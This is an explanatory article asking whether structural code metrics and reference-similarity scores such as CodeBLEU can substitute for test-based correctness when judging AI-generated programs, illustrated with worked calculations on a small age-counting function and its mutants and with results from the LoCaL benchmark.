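# Can Code Metrics Stand In for Correctness When Judging AI-Generated Programs?

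## What code metrics count and what it means for a program to be correct

A code metric is a number that a tool computes from a program's text or structure without running the program. Programmers have used code metrics since the 1970s to find code that will be hard to test or maintain. Researchers and companies now also use these metrics to score code written by language models. A tool can measure thousands of programs in seconds, and nobody has to read the programs or know what they are for. Tests take more work because somebody has to determine the right output for each input tried. McCabe (1976) wrote in *A Complexity Measure* that programmers often spend half of their development time on testing. If a metric could be used to separate programs that work from those that don't, it would save a great deal of labour.

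Whether it can depends on what goes into the number, and on what "works" means.

### Structural metrics

A structural metric is computed only from a program's text or control flow. The simplest is lines of code, but even that needs a convention. *Introduction to Code Metrics*, written for Radon, an open-source tool that measures Python programs, defines total, source and logical lines separately; a logical line contains exactly one statement. Flater (2020), in *Quantities and Units for Software Product Measurements*, a catalogue for the US standards agency NIST, points out that any line count depends on how a line is defined. Two tools can therefore report different lengths for the same file without either having a bug.

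**Cyclomatic complexity** is the number of independent paths through a program's control flow. McCabe, who introduced it, draws the program as a graph. Each node is a block of statements that always run one after another, and each edge is a possible move from one block to the next. With e edges, n nodes and p separate graphs (one for each routine), the complexity is

v = e − n + 2p

For a single function p is 1, so the formula becomes edges minus nodes plus 2. McCabe's first example has 9 edges and 6 nodes, which gives 5. Drawing the graph is unnecessary for a simple function, because its complexity equals the number of decision points plus one. McCabe counts each condition in a compound test separately, and Radon does the same. It adds one for every "if", every loop and every "and" or "or", but nothing for an "else". A function with one loop containing one "if" that joins two comparisons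 with "and" has three decision points, so its complexity is 4.

The independent paths in that definition form a basis in the sense of linear algebra, meaning that combinations of them generate every other path. The total number of paths can be far larger. McCabe gives the example of a 50-line program made of 25 "if" statements in a row, which has a complexity of only 26 but about 33.5 million distinct paths (2 to the power 25).

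McCabe wanted a better rule for splitting programs into modules. Some companies limited modules by length, to 50 lines at IBM for example, but a short module can still be untestable, as the row of "if" statements shows. McCabe proposed limiting complexity to 10 instead, a ceiling he called "reasonable, but not magical", and used v as the minimum number of independent paths a tester should try. He wrote that even the full testing procedure "will by no means guarantee or prove the software".

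He also proved that inserting or deleting "functional statements", meaning statements that do not branch, leaves the complexity unchanged. He saw this as a merit because it makes the measure independent of physical size. But these statements contain most of the arithmetic, so a programmer could delete the line that computes the answer without changing v.

One piece of evidence in McCabe's paper points the other way. A project team gave him 24 Fortran subroutines from a large graphics system, and he found complexities as high as 64. The team then told him that it had picked those subroutines because they were troublesome, and its own ranking of them by reliability closely matched the ranking by complexity. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the subroutines came from a single project, McCabe gives no figure for the match, and he does not check whether the troublesome subroutines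 were simply the long ones.

**Halstead measures** start from symbols instead of branches. Maurice Halstead, who published them in 1977, divided a program's symbols into operators (such as plus signs and assignments) and operands (variables and constants). Write n1 and n2 for the numbers of distinct operators and operands, and N1 and N2 for the totals with repeats. Then:

- vocabulary: n = n1 + n2
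- length: N = N1 + N2
- volume: V = N log2 n
- difficulty: D = (n1 / 2) × (N2 / n2)
- effort: E = D × V

Volume, V, is the number of bits needed to write the program down symbol by symbol, since picking one symbol from a vocabulary of n takes log2 n bits. According to Flater, Halstead defined difficulty by comparing a program's volume with that of the most succinct version anyone could write in any language. Nobody can measure that ideal version, so the formula above estimates the ratio. The estimate rises when a program uses more kinds of operator and when it repeats its operands more often.

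The line `avg = (a + b + c) / 3` has four distinct operators, used five times in total, if the pair of brackets counts as one operator. It also has five distinct operands, each used once. Its vocabulary is therefore 9 and its length 10, so its volume is 10 × log2 9, or about 31.7. Its difficulty is 2 and its effort is about 63.

Halstead meant effort (E) to predict human labour. Dividing E by 18 is supposed to give the programmer's time in seconds (three and a half seconds for this line). The 18 is a rate of "elementary mental discriminations" per second, named after the psychologist John Stroud, though Flater notes that the value came from Halstead. In the earlier *'Software Science' revisited*, Flater (2018) concluded that the measures make better sense as counts of symbols than as counts of unobservable mental events.

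Unlike the other metrics here, Halstead's system includes an estimate of errors. Radon computes this "number of delivered bugs" as the volume divided by 3000 (V / 3000), which gives about 0.01 bugs for the averaging line above. This is perhaps a tolerable guess at how many errors a large body of code contains, because more code leaves more room for mistakes. But since the estimate depends only on volume, it can't identify which of two equally long functions contains the mistake.

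**The Maintainability Index** combines the measures above in one score. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister developed it in the early 1990s, and Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, recounts how. They took a number of Hewlett-Packard systems written in C and Pascal, between 1,000 and 10,000 lines each, and asked engineers to rate the maintainability of each system from 1 to 100. They computed 40 metrics for the same systems and used regression to find the combination that best matched the ratings. With V for Halstead volume, G for cyclomatic complexity and L for lines of code, the version in common use is

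MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

So the quantity behind the coefficients is an opinion about upkeep, held by engineers at one company about programs from the late 1980s.

The raw score has a maximum of 171 and no minimum. Microsoft added the index to its Visual Studio programming environment in 2007. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) explains that the developers found no use in distinguishing among negative scores, so they set those to zero and multiplied the rest by 100/171, which gives a scale from 0 to 100. Scores of 20 and above show green, 10 to 19 yellow, and 0 to 9 red. The developers chose low thresholds so that a red mark would almost certainly mean a real problem.

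A function with a volume of 1,000, a complexity of 10 and 50 lines scores about 41 on this scale, comfortably green. Now double each ingredient in turn. Doubling the lines costs 6.6 points, doubling the volume costs 2.1, and doubling the complexity costs 1.3. The software-engineering blog Shape of Code likewise puts Halstead's contribution at around a third of that of lines of code, and McCabe's at least ten times smaller. This is close to Van Deursen's main complaint. All the ingredients track size, he argues, so a developer might as well count lines, which are easier to understand. He cites a 2012 study by Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, who compared four versions of one application, each built by a different company, and found that size was underrated as a measure of maintainability and the sophisticated metrics overrated. (Not everyone agrees. One developer replied to Van Deursen that years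 of using the index on large systems had made it a handy way to choose which function to clean up first.)

The Maintainability Index also has several versions. Flater found 13 candidate definitions in papers that the metric's developers and their associates published between 1993 and 1997. Radon adds a term for the share of comment lines, and its documentation describes the index as "still a very experimental metric". The documentation also gives one well-known variant with base-2 logarithms, where Flater gives natural logarithms. Using base 2 would make the penalties for volume and length 44% larger. Comparing Maintainability Index scores from two papers is risky unless both used the same tool.

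When Microsoft announced its version, a reader asked why the index left out unit-test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. A member of the team answered that he liked the idea of a metric that included coverage, but did not accept that code with more tests is more maintainable. His answer is reasonable for maintainability, but it also means that a function can get a green score when it has no tests or fails all of them.

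**Cognitive complexity** is the newest of these measures. Campbell (2021), in *Cognitive Complexity*, a white paper from the software company SonarSource, argues that McCabe's number works very well for testability but poorly for maintainability, because code with the same number of paths can be easy or hard to follow. Her metric is a set of scoring rules rather than a single equation. A tool adds points wherever something interrupts reading from top to bottom, such as a loop, a recursive call or a chain of logical operators. Nesting adds more points, so a loop inside another loop scores higher than two loops in a row. SonarSource describes high scores as strong predictors of future defects, reasoning that people struggle to test and change code they can't understand. This claim is about later work on confusing code. The metric doesn't measure whether the code is correct now, so a clear function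 that computes the wrong thing still gets a good (low) score.

In *A Rational Foundation for Software Metrology* (2016), Flater, Black and colleagues observe that most software metrics are simple counts that people use as indicators of complex, abstract qualities. For the metrics here, those qualities are testing effort, writing effort, ease of maintenance and ease of reading. In a later catalogue, Flater cautions that cyclomatic complexity only ranks programs when it is used as a measure of complexity, even though 20 is twice 10 when it is used as a count of paths. The Maintainability Index also only ranks programs, so a score of 40 does not mean "twice as maintainable" as a score of 20.

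### Counts of findings, and likeness to a reference

Researchers who judge generated code also use numbers of two other kinds, and it is worth keeping them apart from the structural metrics.

Static analysis is automatic inspection of code without running it. A tool checks the program against a list of rules and reports violations and suspected defects. Pylint does this for Python, and SonarSource's SonarQube does it for many languages. The number of findings can then be used as a metric. One finding may concern a missing comment, and another a variable that the program uses but never defines, which will crash it if that line runs. So the count can give some information about failure. It also overlaps with structural metrics, since SonarQube reports a function as a problem when its cognitive complexity is too high. But the rules don't depend on the program's task, and are the same whether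 it is meant to sort names or compute tax.

A reference-based metric scores how closely generated code resembles a known correct solution to the same task. CodeBLEU is the best-known example. Unlike the other metrics, reference-based metrics need a correct solution, and comparing code with that solution brings some information about the task into the score.

### Correctness is a relation to a specification

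A specification defines what a program should do on each allowed input. A program is correct if its behaviour matches its specification on every allowed input. In symbols, let D be the set of allowed inputs and S(x) the set of acceptable outputs for input x. A program P is correct with respect to S if P(x) belongs to S(x) for every x in D, so a single unacceptable output makes it incorrect.

A program written by the language model GPT-4o shows why the phrase "with respect to S" matters. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an illustration. The program was written for a problem in HumanEval, a collection of 164 Python problems. The task is to return the even digits between two positive integers, but GPT-4o's program returns all the even numbers between them. Given 2 and 12, it returns 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, which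 is wrong because 10 and 12 are not digits and the answer should stop at 8.

If one word of the problem were changed so that it asked for the even *numbers* between two integers, the same program would be correct. Its text would be unchanged, so its line count, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume and Maintainability Index would be too. Any rule that takes only those scores as input must therefore give the same verdict for both versions of the problem, and one of those verdicts will be false.

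Whether a program is correct depends on its specification as well as its code. A structural metric takes only the program as input, so even a more sophisticated formula could not determine correctness.

A defender of metrics can fairly reply that the specification stays fixed during an evaluation. Each program in a benchmark answers a known task, and the wrong programs that models write for such tasks may tend to look different from the correct ones. They might be longer or more tangled, for instance when a model piles up special cases. The argument above doesn't rule this out. But the defender is then claiming only that the metric correlates with correctness in this population of programs, not that it measures correctness, and needs data to support even the weaker claim.

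Each program in the data needs a label, correct or incorrect, and researchers nearly always get it from tests. A test suite is a finite list of inputs, each with a check on the output. Test results depend on the specification, since whoever wrote the checks had to know what the program was for. A correct program passes every sound test, but an incorrect program can also pass every test in a suite. For example, GPT-4o's program returns the right digits when given 2 and 8, so it would pass a suite with only that test.

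The usual summary of test results is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a model's first program passes all the tests. If a model's first attempts pass on 123 of HumanEval's 164 problems, its pass@1 is 75%. Pass@1 is a special case of pass@k, which Sepidband and colleagues define as the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. They also apply the term to single programs, where pass@1 is either 1 or 0. When a study reports that a metric predicts pass@1, it usually means the metric predicts this 1-or-0 label.

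### Three statistics for reading the experiments

**Correlation** measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise together along a straight line, at −1 one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. Researchers can include a pass-or-fail label by counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Because many code metrics only rank programs, researchers often correlate ranks instead of raw scores. Squaring an ordinary correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9%.

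A correlation between code complexity and failure may only reflect program length. Hard tasks tend to need long programs, which have more branches and symbols, and models fail hard tasks more often. Complexity could therefore correlate with failure even if it added no information beyond the line count.

**Partial correlation** is the standard check. It is the association between two quantities that remains when a third, such as code length, is held constant. If r(xy) is the correlation between complexity and failure, and r(xz) and r(yz) are the correlations of each with length, the partial correlation is

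(r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose complexity correlates with failure at 0.38, which looks respectable. Suppose also that complexity correlates with length at 0.9 and failure correlates with length at 0.4. The top of the fraction is 0.38 − 0.36, or 0.02, the bottom is about 0.40, and the partial correlation comes out at 0.05. Nearly all of the apparent signal was length. (The numbers are invented, but a correlation of 0.9 between a complexity score and length would surprise nobody who has read Van Deursen.)

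Even after controlling for length, a metric may correlate with correctness across a whole benchmark only because it identifies the tasks on which models often fail. To replace tests, it would have to do something harder and identify which of several programs written for the *same* task work.

The **base rate** is the accuracy reached by always guessing the more common outcome. If 900 of 1,000 programs pass their tests, guessing that every program is correct gives 90% accuracy. A metric-based predictor with 88% accuracy does worse than that, and one with 91% does only one percentage point better. Guessing that every program is correct also misses all 100 broken programs, which are the ones the tests are meant to catch.

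## A wrong program with the same scores as the right one

Take one task and two programs written for it. The task is to count the people aged 18 or over in a list of ages, which are whole numbers. A correct Python function needs six lines:

```python
def count_adults(ages):
    n = 0
    for a in ages:
        if a >= 18:
            n += 1
    return n
```

Changing `>=` to `>` produces a mutant, a copy of a program with one small deliberate change. Both versions return 2 for the ages 12, 30 and 45. For the ages 17, 18 and 19, the original returns 2 but the mutant returns 1. The mutant skips anyone who is exactly 18, so its result is wrong whenever the list includes an 18-year-old and right otherwise.

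### The scores by hand

Radon calculates the correct program's cyclomatic complexity as 3, starting at 1 and adding one for the "for" and one for the "if". The mutant has the same loop and the same "if", so its complexity is also 3.

Radon counts fewer symbols for the Halstead measures than the textbook method does. It counts arithmetic, comparison and logical operators and their operands, but skips plain assignments, function calls, loops and `return`. Here it counts two operators (`>=` and the addition in `n += 1`) and four operands (`a`, `18`, `n` and `1`). Each occurs once, so the vocabulary and the length are both 6, and the volume is 6 × log2 6, or about 15.5. The mutant has `>` instead of `>=`, which changes none of these counts.

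The Maintainability Index then follows from the volume, the complexity and the six lines. The function has no comments, so Radon's extra term for comments is zero:

171 − 5.2 ln 15.5 − 0.23 × 3 − 16.2 ln 6 ≈ 127.0

Multiplying by 100/171 gives 74.3 for both versions. Radon also turns scores into letter grades, giving an A ("low risk - simple block") to any complexity from 1 to 5 and an A to any maintainability index above 19. The correct function and the mutant get an A on both scales.

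Counting symbols more carefully would not separate the two versions either. If assignments, keywords and every use of a variable in the function body are counted, both versions have 6 distinct operators, 6 distinct operands and a length of 15, which raises the volume to about 54. The volumes would differ only if one of the comparison signs already occurred elsewhere in the function, and that difference would come from the repeated sign, regardless of which version was correct.

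Radon's sparse counting does produce some odd coincidences of its own. rdbliss (2018), in *Incorrect number of distinct operators in Halstead metric*, a bug report on Radon's GitHub page, complained that the tool treats whole expressions as operands. Another user replied with Radon's output for a short sorting program: 2 operators, 4 operands and a volume of 15.51. Those are exactly the age counter's Halstead scores, for a program that does something else entirely. (Its cyclomatic complexity is higher, so the full set of scores would still tell the two apart.)

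### Shorter versions, right and wrong

Python can do the same job in a function whose body is one line:

```python
def count_adults(ages):
    return sum(a >= 18 for a in ages)
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so the sum is the number of adults. This version returns the same answer as the six-line original for every list of ages. Its complexity is 2, since Radon adds one for the loop inside the brackets. It has one operator and two operands, so its volume is 3 × log2 3, or 4.8. Cutting the code from six lines to two raises its Maintainability Index to 88.4.

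The table lists these scores and those of three more faulty versions. One omits the age test and counts everybody. Another moves `n = 0` inside the loop, so the count restarts for each person.

| Version | Complexity | Volume | Estimated bugs | Maintainability Index | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, `a >= 18` | 3 | 15.5 | 0.0052 | 74.3 | yes |
| Loop, `a > 18` | 3 | 15.5 | 0.0052 | 74.3 | no |
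| Loop, `n = 0` moved inside | 3 | 15.5 | 0.0052 | 74.3 | no |
| Loop, no age test | 2 | 4.8 | 0.0016 | 79.7 | no |
| One line, `a >= 18` | 2 | 4.8 | 0.0016 | 88.4 | yes |
| One line, `a > 18` | 2 | 4.8 | 0.0016 | 88.4 | no |

A wrong program can have the same scores as a correct one, so no pass mark, and no formula that combines the columns, can accept the first row of the table and reject the second. Correct programs can also have different scores, but this is a smaller problem because a pass mark of 70 could accept both 74.3 and 88.4. The wrong one-liner and the loop that omits the age check both score better than the correct loop in every column.

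### Halstead's bug estimate

The "estimated bugs" column is the volume divided by 3000, so it doesn't measure correctness directly, despite its name. The correct loop and its mutant both get 0.0052, or about one error in every 193 functions of this size, though only the mutant contains an error. Removing the age test cuts the estimate by more than two thirds, because it removes text.

People do read the estimate as a count of errors. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how language models have changed the style of code. They had 11 models write solutions to 200 programming-contest problems, 32 times per problem, and compared the results with human submissions. They report that models can produce code with "lower Halstead difficulty and fewer bugs", but they calculated those bugs with a formula rather than finding them by running the code. Their formula also differs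 from Radon's. It raises Halstead's effort to the power 2/3 and divides that by 3000, which gives 0.0021 for the age counter instead of 0.0052, and 0.0021 for the mutant too.

The same paper draws a similar inference from cyclomatic complexity. Most of the models wrote simpler C and C++ than the humans did, and all of them wrote more complex Python. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may mean models can produce high-quality solutions in C and C++ but tend to underperform in Python. That is fine as a remark about style, but the complexity scores alone don't support it as a claim about which programs work.

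### Would a better formula help?

Many programs share each score, so a newer, finer metric might separate these two loops and still give other wrong programs the same scores as correct ones. If we keep the loop as it is and vary only the comparison, we can use any of Python's six comparison operators and any whole-number threshold from 2 to 150 (0 and 1 already occur in the function, so reusing them could change some counts). That makes 894 programs, all with the scores in the first row of the table. Only two are correct, `a >= 18` and `a > 17`.

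The second of those shows that `>` is wrong only next to 18, and only for this task. As with GPT-4o's even-number program, a small change to the task's wording (here to "over 18") would make the wrong program correct. So even a metric that gave all 894 programs different scores could not identify the two correct ones without taking the task into account.

Complexity measures are designed to depend on more than a program's behaviour. Weyuker (1988), in *Evaluating software complexity measures*, proposed nine properties that a good measure should have and tested four measures against them: the number of statements, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's effort and a measure of data flow. None of the four had all nine. The fourth property, as *A Formal Evaluation of DepDegree Based on Weyuker's Properties* (Beyer and Häring, 2014) sets it out, requires that there be two programs with identical behaviour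 and different scores. Beyer and Häring give the example of two programs that find the smallest of three numbers, one with nested "if" statements and one with a simple sequence. A reader will find the second easier to follow, so it makes sense for their complexity scores to differ. But two programs that behave identically are either both correct or both incorrect.

Weyuker's eighth property requires that renaming things leave the score unchanged. Beyer and Häring acknowledge that a well-chosen name shows a reader what the programmer intended, but hold that a structural measure must still ignore it. In those six lines, the name `count_adults` is the only hint of what the function is for, and any measure with the eighth property ignores that name.

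Two of the properties require a metric to be more sensitive to what a program computes. The seventh requires that reordering a program's statements can change its score, since order often determines the result. Cyclomatic complexity and Halstead's effort both lack this property, which is why moving `n = 0` into the loop changed nothing in the table. DepDegree, the measure that Beyer and Häring favour, has all nine properties. For every use of a variable, it counts the assignments its value could have come from, then adds up these counts. The correct age counter scores 6. The version with `n = 0` inside the loop scores 5, so the score does change, but it makes the broken program look simpler. The mutant with `a > 18` scores 6, the same as the original, because changing a comparison sign doesn't alter the flow of data.

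In *On Weyuker's axioms for software complexity measures*, Cherniavsky and Smith (1991) constructed a measure that has all nine properties but is of no practical use for measuring complexity. They concluded that the properties are necessary but not sufficient. Having all nine therefore can't show that a metric measures correctness either, and Weyuker never proposed them for that purpose.

### Rice's theorem

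No procedure can determine for every program whether it is correct, even one that does more than count symbols. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. His theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. Counting the people aged 18 or over is one such property.

No checker can read any function, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the function counts adults. If one existed, then for any program Q and any input, we could write a new function that runs Q on that input, discards the result, and then counts the adults in its own list with the six correct lines. The new function is correct if Q finishes, but incorrect if Q runs forever, because it then never returns an answer. The checker's verdict on the new function would therefore reveal whether Q finishes.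 Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so no such checker can exist.

A metric with a pass mark is a procedure of this kind. It takes any program, always finishes and returns a verdict, so some of its verdicts must be wrong. This holds for every possible formula, including those learned from data and even those with the specification built in.

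Rice's theorem is the most general argument here and probably the least useful. It applies to every method of checking programs, so it gives no reason to prefer tests to metrics. Its limits can also be avoided. A tool may return "don't know", accept only programs in a restricted form, or require a proof along with the program. If the specification allows only a finite set of inputs and sets a time limit, the program can in principle be run on all of them. Nor does the theorem make any particular program uncheckable, and it is clear which of the two age counters is right. The mutant is a more serious problem for code metrics, because they fail there on six lines that any beginner could check.

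### A guarantee and a statistical association

All of these arguments address the guarantee that every program scoring on the good side of some threshold is correct. One mutant refutes that guarantee, but it doesn't refute a statistical association across a population of programs, such as "among programs that this model writes for these tasks, the complex ones fail more often", just as one healthy smoker doesn't refute the link between smoking and lung cancer.

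A metric can correlate with correctness and still be of little use for judging programs. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model writes 50 simple programs and 50 complex ones, and that 90% of the simple programs and 60% of the complex ones are correct. The correlation between simplicity and correctness is about 0.35, which many researchers would be glad to report. But most programs in both groups are correct, so the best prediction for every program is "correct", whatever its complexity. That prediction is right 75% of the time, the same as without the metric. If only 40% of the complex programs were correct, using complexity would raise accuracy from the base rate of 65% to 75%.

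The same association could help a reviewer decide which programs to check. In the first case, 25 of the 100 programs are wrong and 20 of those are complex, so a reviewer with time to check only half of the programs would do well to choose the complex half. Software engineers have long wanted metrics for this kind of triage in code written by people. In 2007, Tim Menzies, Jeremy Greenwald and Art Frank published a paper on learning to predict defects from measurements of a program's text. *Retrospective*, a 2025 look back at that paper, reports that by 2016 it was drawing more citations per month than any other paper in software engineering, which is evidence of demand for such predictions but not of their accuracy.

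The strength of the association for generated code depends on what kinds of mistakes models make, since a model does not pick at random among the 894 versions of the age counter. If its wrong programs are mostly close to correct ones, with a boundary off by one or a word of the task misread, structural scores will hardly separate the two within a task. The scores could do much better if the wrong programs are as tangled as a defender of metrics would expect. Only experiments on programs written by models can settle which kind of mistake is more common.

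## Scoring generated code by its likeness to a reference solution

A reference-based metric compares code with a solution to the same task, so it can give the correct age counter and its mutant different scores. To stand in for correctness, it must also give the correct program the higher score.

Researchers often rely on these scores. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that evaluated code with CodeBLEU, the most popular of the metrics it studied.

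### BLEU and shared word sequences

CodeBLEU grew out of BLEU, which researchers in machine translation introduced in 2002 to compare a computer's translation with a human one. BLEU cuts both texts into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words (or, in code, n consecutive symbols). It then calculates p(n), the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram that the candidate repeats counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. The usual version takes n from 1 to 4 and combines the four shares:

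BLEU = BP × (p(1) × p(2) × p(3) × p(4))^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short candidates, which could otherwise score well by containing only a few phrases likely to match the reference. Let c be the candidate's length and r the reference's length. BP is 1 if c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r.

The reference here is the six-line age counter, which has 24 symbols. The mutant changes one of them, `>=`, so it matches the reference on 23 of 24 single symbols, 21 of 23 pairs, 19 of 22 triples and 17 of 21 runs of four. The two programs are the same length, so there is no length penalty, and the mutant's BLEU score is 0.88. The correct one-line version has only 17 symbols, and it matches on 14 of 17 single symbols, 10 of 16 pairs, 7 of 15 triples and 4 of 14 runs of four. Because it is shorter than the reference, its score is also multiplied by a length penalty of 0.66, which brings it to 0.34, far below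 the score of the incorrect mutant.

The same thing happens with programs that models write. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They found that wrong programs written by Codex often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. They plotted the scores of correct and wrong programs for four randomly chosen tasks, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. *VerilogEval* (2023) has similar plots for two tasks in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. Each plot covers a single task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain the overlap. Chen and colleagues judged programs by tests instead, and most of the field followed them.

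### CodeBLEU's four parts

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, had already argued that BLEU suits code badly. A programming language has few keywords, its programs have a tree structure, and a small change of variable can alter the result completely. Their metric is a weighted average of four scores:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × keyword-weighted match + γ × syntax-tree match + δ × data-flow match

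The keyword-weighted match compares only single symbols and gives reserved words such as `for` and `return` five times the weight of other symbols. The syntax-tree match parses each program into a tree of statements and expressions. It drops the leaves, which include the names, and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. The data-flow match uses a graph of where each variable's value comes from. It renames the variables in order of appearance, so the choice of names doesn't affect the score, and calculates the share of the reference's links that also occur in the candidate.

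Ren and colleagues illustrate the need for the data-flow match with a function that should return the average of an array. The candidate returns `x` where the reference returns `y`. It scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and full marks on the syntax-tree match, although its result is wrong. Its data-flow match is lower because the returned value comes from a different variable. In two other toy examples, a correct program with one renamed variable scores 75.7 on BLEU, and a program with a missing bracket and wrong data types scores 75.4. CodeBLEU separates them much better, with scores of 88.0 and 69.7.

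CodeBLEU doesn't help with the age counter. A comparison sign is a leaf of the syntax tree and doesn't affect where any value comes from, so the mutant gets full marks for both syntax and data flow. Its keyword-weighted match is 43/44. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which put the mutant's CodeBLEU at 0.99, higher than its BLEU score. The correct one-liner loses marks on all four parts because it has no `if`, no separate loop statement and no variable `n`.

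The original paper supported CodeBLEU by comparing its scores with human ratings. Ten programmers rated the output of several systems from 1 to 5, and for programs written from a description, the correlation between CodeBLEU and the ratings was 0.977. However, this correlation was calculated from only four points, one average per system, and plain BLEU reached 0.967 on the same four. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) points out that Ren and colleagues compared CodeBLEU only with BLEU and accuracy (the share of outputs identical to the reference), and that the metric needed further assessment.

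### Three later metrics

CrystalBLEU works like BLEU but first discards the most common n-grams in the programming language. Even unrelated Python functions often share sequences such as a closing bracket followed by a colon, so these matches are weak evidence of what the functions do.

*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) replaces exact matching with a neural network that turns every symbol into a vector based on the surrounding code and the task description, if there is one. The metric pairs each symbol with the most similar symbol in the other program and averages these similarities in both directions. Two variables with different names can match if they play the same role. In a Java example from the paper, the reference finds the position of an item in a list. CodeBERTScore ranks a correct candidate with a differently written loop above one that only reports whether the item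 is there. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both rank the incorrect candidate higher.

*CodeScore* (2023) describes a language model trained on programs and their test results to predict what share of tests a program passes and whether it runs at all. The model can take the reference, the task description or both as input. It scores new programs without running them, although producing its training data required running many programs.

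### Looks Can Lie

Dristi and Dwyer tested four of these metrics (CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore) on a benchmark they call LoCaL, short for "Looks Can Lie". They introduce it with three functions that are supposed to check whether a text reads the same backwards. The first, slightly shortened here, compares each letter with its mirror image:

```python
def is_palindrome(text):
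    for i in range(len(text)):
        if text[i] != text[-1 - i]:
            return False
    return True
```

The second function is a mutant that uses `==` instead of `!=`. The third renames the variable and replaces the whole loop with `text == text[::-1]`, which compares the text with its reverse.

Dristi and Dwyer measure how similar two programs look by averaging a score based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other and a score for the similarity of their syntax trees. This surface similarity is 0.99 between the original and the mutant, but only 0.48 between the original and the correct rewrite. They also report functional similarity, the share of inputs on which two programs return the same output, which is 0.00 for the mutant and 1.00 for the rewrite.

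The functional similarity of 0.00 can't be exact, because the original and the mutant agree on some inputs. Both return False for "abc", the original because "a" and "c" differ and the mutant because the middle letter equals itself. The same happens for every text of odd length that isn't a palindrome. The score therefore depends on which inputs are tried. The mutant gets every non-empty palindrome wrong, but it is a little less wrong than the example suggests.

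LoCaL has 3,117 pairs of Python programs, each made up of a reference solution from one of four existing benchmarks and a variant of it. A mutation tool produced 2,652 of the variants by making a small change to the code. The other 465 are faster versions of the same program, which either came with the original benchmark or were written by GPT-4. To label a pair, Dristi and Dwyer ran both programs on automatically generated inputs, 2,000 for single functions and 1,000 for whole programs, and averaged the share of matching outputs over five rounds. Random inputs are often invalid (a function may require a sorted list, for example), so GPT-4 drafted rules for each task's inputs and the researchers checked them by hand.

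As intended, the mutants have high surface similarity (0.92 on average) and low functional similarity (0.09), while the optimised versions have lower surface similarity (0.64) and high functional similarity (0.985).

These labels measure agreement, which is a more lenient standard than correctness. If the inputs to the age counter were lists of five ages drawn evenly from 0 to 99, its mutant would agree with the original on about 95% of them and get a label of 0.95, although it is wrong. Most of LoCaL's mutants are much more badly broken, and almost any test would catch them, so a metric that fails on LoCaL is failing on cases that are easy for a tester.

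**Correlation with surface similarity.** The first experiment used 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs that do the same thing, so a metric of functional similarity should give every pair the same score. Instead, the scores rose with surface similarity, with rank correlations of 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore. The CodeBLEU result is nearly true by construction, because most of the metric's weight goes to matching text and trees, which surface similarity also measures. The CodeBERTScore result is more damaging, because its vectors were meant to reduce the dependence on wording. CrystalBLEU's figure may be too low, because the metric often returned zero after discarding common n-grams. Dristi and Dwyer expect that the correlation would be higher with fewer zeros.

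The CrystalBLEU paper proposed judging a metric by its distinguishability, which is its average score for equivalent pairs of programs divided by its average for non-equivalent pairs. A good metric's ratio should be well above 1. The paper's non-equivalent pairs were solutions to different problems, and CrystalBLEU did very well. Dristi and Dwyer repeated this with 100 equivalent and 100 non-equivalent Python pairs. They then replaced the non-equivalent pairs with programs paired with their mutants, keeping only mutants that never agreed with the original in testing. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

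| Metric | Score, equivalent pairs | Score, different problems | Score, mutants | Distinguishability, different problems | Distinguishability, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 8.60 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

All four ratios are below 1, so on average every metric scored the broken mutants higher than the equivalent programs. CrystalBLEU's ratio fell the most. Its 8.60 was high largely because the denominator was close to zero, since solutions to different problems share little once the common n-grams are removed. CodeBERTScore appears to do best at 0.90, but only because it gives high scores to nearly everything, including 0.71 to programs that solve different problems.

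The original test was also poorly suited to judging generated code, because distinguishing programs that do different tasks, such as sorting and calculating tax, doesn't require a metric.

Across LoCaL, the average gap between a metric's score and the true functional similarity ranged from 0.73 (CrystalBLEU) to 0.80 (CodeBLEU), out of a maximum of 1. A dummy metric that returned 0 for every pair would have an average gap of about 0.23, because 85% of the pairs are mutants and most of those are badly broken.

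### How often such pairs arise

That last comparison also shows that LoCaL is unusual. Dristi and Dwyer chose pairs of programs that look alike but behave differently, or the reverse, so the benchmark shows that the metrics can fail badly but not how often they do in ordinary use.

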